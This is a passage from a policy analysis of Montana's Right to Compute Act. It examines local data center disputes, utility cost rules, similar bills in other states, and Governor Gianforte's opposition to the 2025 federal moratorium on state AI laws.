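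Missoula's better defense may be that the Act does not apply. The city could argue that zoning only regulates where a business may operate, and that CubCloud must first prove an infringement of its property or free-expression rights. If the city won this dispute over the "infringes" clause, most ordinary zoning of data centers would be safe from the Act. If it lost, other local governments would need to have evidence ready to defend similar rules.

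The city has been in conflict with the state over computing before. An earlier state law required the city to permit cryptocurrency mines in certain districts and to treat them like data centers, according to Missoula Current. That law dealt with one use of land, whereas the Act gives a court much less guidance about what a city may do.

### Yellowstone County and the Broadview project

In August 2025 Quantica Infrastructure proposed a data center campus on about 5,000 acres near Broadview, north of Billings. Residents objected to the likely effects on water and electricity rates and circulated a petition to require approval from two-thirds of the county's registered voters before anyone could build or expand a data center. The petition drew more than 7,000 signatures, according to Vanderby's *How Montana’s ‘Right to Compute Act’ stymies data center regulation* (2026).

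Vanderby reports that the Act had effectively prevented the county commissioners from acting. In September 2026, the commission's chair, Mark Morse, said, "We don't know what we have the power to do." This is evidence that the Act discourages local regulation, but Morse was unsure what the law allowed, and no court had ruled that the county could not regulate Quantica.

Deputy County Attorney Steve Williams saw a different problem with the voter-approval initiative. He told the commissioners on July 7, 2026, that it probably conflicted with *Treasure County v. Edlund*, a recent Montana Supreme Court decision. *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026) reports that Williams said the court had struck down a citizens' initiative on wind farms because it exceeded counties' zoning authority. He considered the case "almost directly on point."

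The commissioners voted unanimously to ask a district court whether the initiative was legal. Their office had earlier approved the petition for signature gathering, according to KXLF's *Yellowstone County asks judge to weigh in on legality of data-center initiative*. The county argued in its complaint that the initiative "exceeds the county's statutory authority." Kassi Solberg, who led the petition drive, objected that the county was using residents' taxes to sue her, according to KXLF's *Broadview citizens still pursuing to have voters approve data centers*.

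*Edlund* concerned wind farms, which are not computational resources, so its reasoning does not depend on the Act. The initiative would face the same objection even if the legislature repealed the Act. Repeal would help the commissioners, who can use the county's ordinary zoning powers and would no longer have to worry about strict scrutiny.

The county went back to court in October over a new initiative that would require it to disclose immediately any communications between its employees and people in the data center industry. The commissioners voted 3 to 0 to seek another ruling (Tollefson, 2026, *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center*). The Act is an even less likely obstacle to this initiative, because requiring the county to disclose its own communications hardly restricts anyone's use of a computer.

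### Missoula County's moratorium and the nuisance exception

On July 9, 2026, Missoula County's commissioners unanimously paused all new and expanded data centers outside the city for up to a year, despite the Act. The county's government is separate from the city's. Krambu, an Idaho company, had applied to build an AI data center of up to 29 megawatts at an old mill site in Bonner. The landowner withdrew his support that week after hearing from the public, but the commissioners went ahead with the pause. All 30 people who commented at the hearing supported it.

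A separate state law on interim zoning required the county to identify an emergency and begin studying it within 30 days, and it lets the county extend the moratorium only once, for another year. County attorney John Hart said the county has no authority to ban data centers permanently. In Fairbanks' account, he did not attribute this to the Act.

If someone challenged the moratorium under the Act, the county would probably rely on the nuisance exception. The exception covers actions that "prevent" a nuisance as well as those that end one, so local governments don't have to wait until noise from a data center is already disturbing the neighbors.

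The exception covers some of the county's reasons better than others. A common-law nuisance is usually an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land or with a right shared by the public. Noise, vibration, generator exhaust and polluted groundwater all fit that definition. But Karen Hughes, the county's planning director, said the crux of the emergency was energy and water consumption. She compared backup power for a 37-megawatt data center to the needs of every household in Missoula. High demand for electricity can raise bills and require new power lines, but buying a lot of power is not normally a nuisance.

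The county can argue for interests that are not on the list, such as a reliable power supply, but it would still have to show that a complete pause was necessary. A temporary pause would be much easier to defend than a permanent ban, because the county can say it needs time to find out which narrower rules would work.

Missoula County's older rules might be easier to challenge than the moratorium. Since 2021, partly in response to the energy use of a cryptocurrency mine in Bonner, the county has required data centers to secure new renewable energy that would not otherwise have reached the grid. That requirement has little to do with nuisance, and a company could propose less restrictive ways to protect the grid. The nuisance exception supports noise limits, setbacks from homes and controls on generators much more strongly.

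### Electricity costs and Gianforte's own measures

Gianforte's actions on data centers have dealt more with electricity and permits than with the right to compute. In June 2026 he intervened in a Public Service Commission case on the terms under which NorthWestern Energy, the state's largest utility, will serve very large customers. As an intervenor he can submit evidence and arguments, but the commission, an elected body that regulates utilities, makes the decision.

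Montana law already requires NorthWestern to seek the commission's review before it serves large data centers, to protect existing customers, according to Earthjustice's *Groups Seek Intervention in NorthWestern Energy Data Center Tariff Proceeding*. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, represents critics of the utility, who filed a complaint after NorthWestern said it did not intend to disclose the effects on existing customers before service began.

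Gianforte has also backed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a commitment to keep the costs of data centers off other customers' bills. The pledge is nonbinding, so a commission order would protect households more reliably. He also brought Montana into FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permit reviews for large infrastructure projects and publishes their timetables. The program can make reviews faster and more predictable, but it does not remove the environmental standards projects must meet.

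In 2025, the legislature passed HB 424, which changed how Montana taxes data centers. That the bill became law does not prove Gianforte signed it, because a Montana bill can become law without the governor's signature.

The commission is a state agency, so the Act binds it. A data center company might argue that a large deposit or a long minimum contract is a "condition" that restricts its use of computers. This argument looks weak because such terms govern the sale of electricity and could also apply to a cement plant.

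Legislators may settle the matter in the session that begins in January 2027. *Lawmakers don't want ratepayers saddled with data center costs* (Szpaller, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an interim committee led by Zolnikov unanimously advanced a draft bill on new customers that need at least 5 megawatts. Under the bill, the commission would have to put these customers in their own class, keep their costs off other customers' bills and require financial guarantees in case they shut down. NorthWestern, which has talked with at least 11 data center developers, objected that preventing every cost shift is unrealistic because somebody is harmed whenever a customer joins or leaves the system.

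The draft fits Zolnikov's stated preference for narrow restrictions. It deals with utility service and would not settle what cities and counties may do under the Act. Szpaller expects other data center bills in the session. Missoula County Commissioner Josh Slotnick has urged residents to lobby legislators because he thinks AI companies will do the same.

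## Copies of the Act in other states, and Gianforte's opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws

Legislators in at least five other states have considered bills like Montana's Right to Compute Act. As far as public records show, none has become law. Gianforte has no visible role in promoting these bills, but in June 2025 he signed a letter asking Congress to let states keep regulating AI.

### Where the idea came from

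The right to compute grew out of older campaigns for access to cryptography and cryptocurrency. Pluribus News traces the New Hampshire version to Steve Cobb, who works for an AI startup in Dubai. Cobb had moved to New Hampshire with the Free State Project, which encourages libertarians to settle there, and later left for Germany. He launched a right-to-compute website, apparently RightToCompute.ai, around early 2024. He also wrote a model policy. Keith Ammon, a Republican state representative who knew Cobb from New Hampshire, credits him with the idea.

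Montana's bill came from the Frontier Institute. Avery told Pluribus News that the bill was partly a response to the more than 600 AI bills state legislatures had considered the year before. Ammon was more worried about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he thought would favor large companies over startups. His amendment, like Montana's Act, could not have blocked that order.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together mostly conservative state legislators and businesses to write model bills, then promoted the idea nationally. Its model bill is nearly identical to Montana's Act and appears to be based on it. The James Madison Institute dates ALEC's adoption of the model to August 11, 2025, almost four months after Gianforte signed the Act. The model also has nine sections, but several of its clauses refer to "sections 1 through 7," the numbering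 of Montana's Act. In February 2026, ALEC (2026) included the model in a guide for state legislators, under a heading about making a state a hub for AI innovation.

### The bills in other states

| State | Bill | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212 | In force since April 2025 |
| New Hampshire | CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | House killed it in January 2026 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | House passed it, Senate sent it to interim study in May 2026 |
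| Ohio | HB 392 | House committee approved it, no House vote by August 2026 |
| South Carolina | H. 4657 | Introduced |
| South Dakota | Not named in press coverage | Under consideration around the start of 2026 |
| Idaho | Not named in press coverage | Failed in committee |

The South Dakota and Idaho entries come from Gizmodo, and the South Carolina one from an early 2026 survey by Barkley and Chinault. There may be other bills.

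Ammon tried twice to establish a right to compute in New Hampshire. His first attempt, CACR 6, would have amended the state constitution to say that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed." It was the more ambitious of the two because a constitutional right binds the legislature as well as city councils. A House committee voted 17 to 0 against it in November 2025, and the full House rejected it by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relating to the right to compute* (2025).

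His second attempt was an ordinary bill, and it got further. At one hearing Ammon had an AI tool give audio testimony to the committee, which Barkley and Chinault think may have been the first time this happened in the country. The committee backed HB 1124 by 15 to 0, and the House passed it by voice vote on March 11, evidently much preferring a right that a later legislature could repeal. The Senate then sent it to interim study, which in the second year of New Hampshire's two-year session usually ends a bill's chances. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as not having become law.

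The House Technology and Innovation Committee has approved Ohio's bill, but the bill still needs a vote in each chamber, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*. It will lapse unless it passes by the end of December 2026, when Ohio's two-year legislative session ends.

### How the wording compares

ALEC's model repeats Montana's legal test word for word, so any state that adopted it would face the same dispute over the "infringes" clause. The model leaves out Montana's requirement for a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure, but it still lists making sure that facilities develop such a policy as a compelling government interest. A state that adopted the model could therefore more easily defend a separate rule requiring one.

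HB 1124 also omits the infrastructure duty, but its legal test is clearer. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to the right to compute* (2026), no government entity could restrict the lawful use of computational resources, "or otherwise infringe" a person's rights to property, free expression or privacy regarding them, unless it met the test. The word "otherwise" suggests that a restriction on computing is enough to trigger the test. The bill also protects any "person," while Montana's Act refers to "citizens," so a company could sue more easily under the New Hampshire bill. In its letter *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC's advocacy arm, ALEC Action, says the bill builds on ALEC's model, but the New Hampshire drafters improved on the model on this point.

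Ohio's bill is more explicit about whom it restrains. One of its main clauses applies to any "political subdivision or state agency," which covers cities, counties and the executive branch but not the legislature. Montana's Act nominally covers state laws too, but its practical effect would be similar because the legislature can override it. Critics could fairly say that these laws set a rule about which level of government decides, and that calling it a fundamental right overstates it.

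Like Montana's Act, these texts do not appear to require a shutdown mechanism. ALEC's model and HB 1124 do not require one, and the official title of Ohio's bill mentions only risk management policies.

Accounts of how the idea spread do not mention Gianforte promoting it outside Montana. Barkley and Chinault credit Avery and the Frontier Institute for the Act. Ammon congratulated Zolnikov and the Montana Legislature in the supporters' press release that Journal of Cyber Policy ran. Nothing suggests that Gianforte campaigned for the idea, but the evidence that he didn't is fairly weak, since a governor can recommend a law to his colleagues without reporters noticing.

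### The federal moratorium of 2025

A month after Gianforte signed the Act, the US House of Representatives passed a much broader limit on AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The ten-year moratorium would have barred states and their local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, though states could still have passed such laws.

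The House text exempted laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to deploy. It also exempted laws of general application that treated AI the same way as other technology with a similar function, and provisions that carried criminal penalties.

The Senate changed the moratorium to fit budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill but excludes most provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senators tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, a $42.5 billion federal fund for extending high-speed internet. States that accepted a share of $500 million in new money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Critics argued that the wording also endangered grants the program had already promised, including about $629 million for Montana.

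### The letter Gianforte signed

On June 27, 2025, 17 Republican governors (2025) wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, asking them to remove the provision. Gianforte's name is in the signature block. A Republican Governors Association release also lists him, as does the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*, which credits Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders with leading the group.

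The governors praised the rest of the package and shared Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. They objected that the moratorium would suspend states' existing protections before any federal rules had been written. They argued that this would put people at risk in the meantime, because AI would greatly change industries and jobs within ten years. They also complained that Congress was "burying" the provision in a large bill without a proper public debate.

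In the letter, the governors also responded to the argument that state rules would help China win the race to develop AI. They agreed that the competition mattered and noted that states had acted against Chinese influence, for example by barring companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party from owning farmland. But they said the country should not sacrifice people's health, safety and prosperity to win. They asked Congress to let states be "laboratories of democracy," where one state can try a policy and others can learn from the result.

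Their best argument is that a national standard could reasonably replace 50 state ones, but the moratorium would have removed the state rules first and left Congress free never to replace them. The letter overstates what the provision covered when it says that states would lose the right to regulate AI "in any way," which ignores the exemptions. One of the laws that Sanders's office mentioned in its release extends Arkansas's law on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, and the House text would probably have spared that law's criminal penalties.

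The only state laws the letter cites are Arkansas's rules on copyright, likenesses and sexually explicit AI images, and Utah's requirement to disclose when someone is dealing with AI. It doesn't mention the Right to Compute Act or the laws on deepfakes and digital likenesses that Gianforte had signed the month before. Those laws would have fitted the argument well. They may be missing only because Sanders's staff wrote the letter and used the examples they knew best.

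Two days later, Republican Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a softer version that would have lasted five years and exempted laws on matters such as child safety and people's likenesses, if those laws did not unduly burden AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The governors probably helped make opposition to the moratorium acceptable among Republicans, but Blackburn's reversal was the more immediate cause of the lopsided vote.

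### Which Montana laws would the moratorium have reached?

The Act's main clause would probably have survived the moratorium. Its purpose is to remove legal obstacles to computing, which closely matches the first exemption in the House text. It also restricts governments, so it is hard to describe as a regulation of AI. The moratorium would probably have suspended the infrastructure duty, which applies to organizations because they use AI, but that duty carries no penalty.

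Montana's laws on specific harms would have fared unevenly under the House text:

- The sexual deepfake laws (SB 413, HB 514 and HB 82) create or expand crimes, so the exemption for criminal penalties would have protected their central provisions.
- HB 513 lets people sue the makers of tools built to copy a particular person. That is civil liability aimed at an AI product, and it is the clearest case of a Montana rule that the moratorium would have blocked.
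- SB 25, on election deepfakes, relies on lawsuits and civil penalties for a first violation and on criminal penalties only for later ones. The state might have kept the power to prosecute a repeat offender while losing the means of establishing the first offense.
- HB 178 limits how Montana's own agencies use AI. Read literally, the moratorium covered it, but the state could have achieved much the same thing by simply telling its employees what software to use.
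- SB 163 covers brain data, whether or not anyone uses AI to analyze it, and would mostly have been safe.

Even HB 513 and SB 25 are uncertain cases, because a lawyer for the state could have argued that punishing someone for publishing a fake regulates that person's conduct and not an AI system. The argument would have been stronger for SB 25, which may also cover edits made without AI, than for HB 513's rule on toolmakers.

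Gianforte therefore had a modest interest in defeating the moratorium, which would have left Montana's best-known technology law almost intact and suspended parts of a few others. A governor who cared only about keeping AI unregulated would have had little reason to sign the letter.

### Is it consistent to resist Congress and restrain cities?

Within about ten weeks, Gianforte signed both a law that makes it harder for cities and counties to regulate computing and a letter opposing a congressional ban on state AI regulation.

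The argument that this is inconsistent draws on the letter's own reasons. If states are laboratories of democracy, then Missoula and Yellowstone County can be too, and their officials are closer to the people who live beside a data center than state officials in Helena are. The worry about a patchwork of rules also applies at both levels. Trump has complained that companies would need approval from 50 states, and a developer in Montana could make the same complaint about the state's 56 counties. Anyone who rejects that complaint as a reason for federal limits on states should at least explain why they accept it as a reason for state limits on local governments.

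Gianforte's support for the Act is arguably consistent with his opposition to the moratorium. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people the powers that the US Constitution does not give the federal government, whereas cities and counties get their powers from the state. Montana's constitution lets some local governments adopt charters with broad powers of self-government, but even they may not do what state law forbids. The Act also allows restrictions that a government can justify, while the moratorium would have blocked the rules it covered regardless of the reasons for them. And because the Act binds state agencies, including those that answer to Gianforte, he accepted some limits on his own administration.

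The second case is stronger, mainly because a demanding test is different from a flat ban. The two positions are consistent if Gianforte believes that states should make the main decisions about AI. They are harder to reconcile if he believes, as the letter suggests, that governments should be free to protect their people and learn from each other's experiments, because that reasoning applies to governments at every level. He has not publicly explained how he reconciles the two positions, so the first reading is only the more charitable one.

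### Later attempts at preemption

In late 2025, despite the Senate's 99–1 vote, House Republican leaders proposed putting a moratorium in the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought such a provision was unlikely to pass after that vote, and Congress left it out of the final bill.

Trump instead signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that directs the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws the administration considers burdensome, and the Commerce Department to identify those laws within 90 days. States with laws it identifies could lose some broadband money. They could keep access to certain grants by agreeing not to enforce their AI laws for as long as the grant funding lasts, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026).

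The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Only Congress can pass a law that preempts state legislation, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2025) explains. The order therefore also calls for a proposed federal statute, which is supposed to spare state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and governments' own use of AI. The order's main named target was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Montana has no comparable law, so it was an unlikely first target for the Justice Department.

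The order still worried some people in Montana. Penny Ronning of the Yellowstone Human Trafficking Task Force had worked for the state's new protections against deepfakes and revenge pornography. She said in KTVH's *Montana child protection advocates concerned about Trump AI executive order* (2025) that federal preemption would make them "null." A broad enough act of Congress could do that, but the order could not. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that the administration would protect children's safety. That promise might not cover deepfakes of adults, which Montana's laws also prohibit.

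Republicans elsewhere disagreed about the order. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said it went too far but supported a national framework if Congress wrote one. Despite Utah's friendly relations with the administration, the White House later told the state's legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill to require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and child-protection plans.

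In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says it would apply to laws related to AI development. That category is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium's, and most of Montana's laws deal with how people use AI. The most likely exception is HB 513's liability for toolmakers. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

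Congress left Washington before the November 2026 elections without passing a bill on AI. *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (Sloan, 2026) reported that by then Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat who chairs the National Governors Association, was forming a bipartisan group of governors to fill the gap. On November 22 the group published its principles in the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). The group wants the federal government to handle national and international risks, states to keep the power to protect their residents, and advanced models to undergo independent safety reviews. Its leaders urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

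In *‘Humans must stay in control’*, Stanciuc (2026) names Moore, Mike Braun of Indiana, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah as leaders of the group. Of the four, only Cox had signed the 2025 letter. Gianforte is not among the leaders, and it is unclear whether he is a member.

Gianforte is not known to have signed or said anything about the defense bill, the executive order or the 2026 draft, although he may have commented somewhere less visible. The 2025 letter does not establish his position on them, because it opposed a ten-year ban with no federal rules to replace the state ones. A governor could sign that letter and still accept a shorter ban with national standards.
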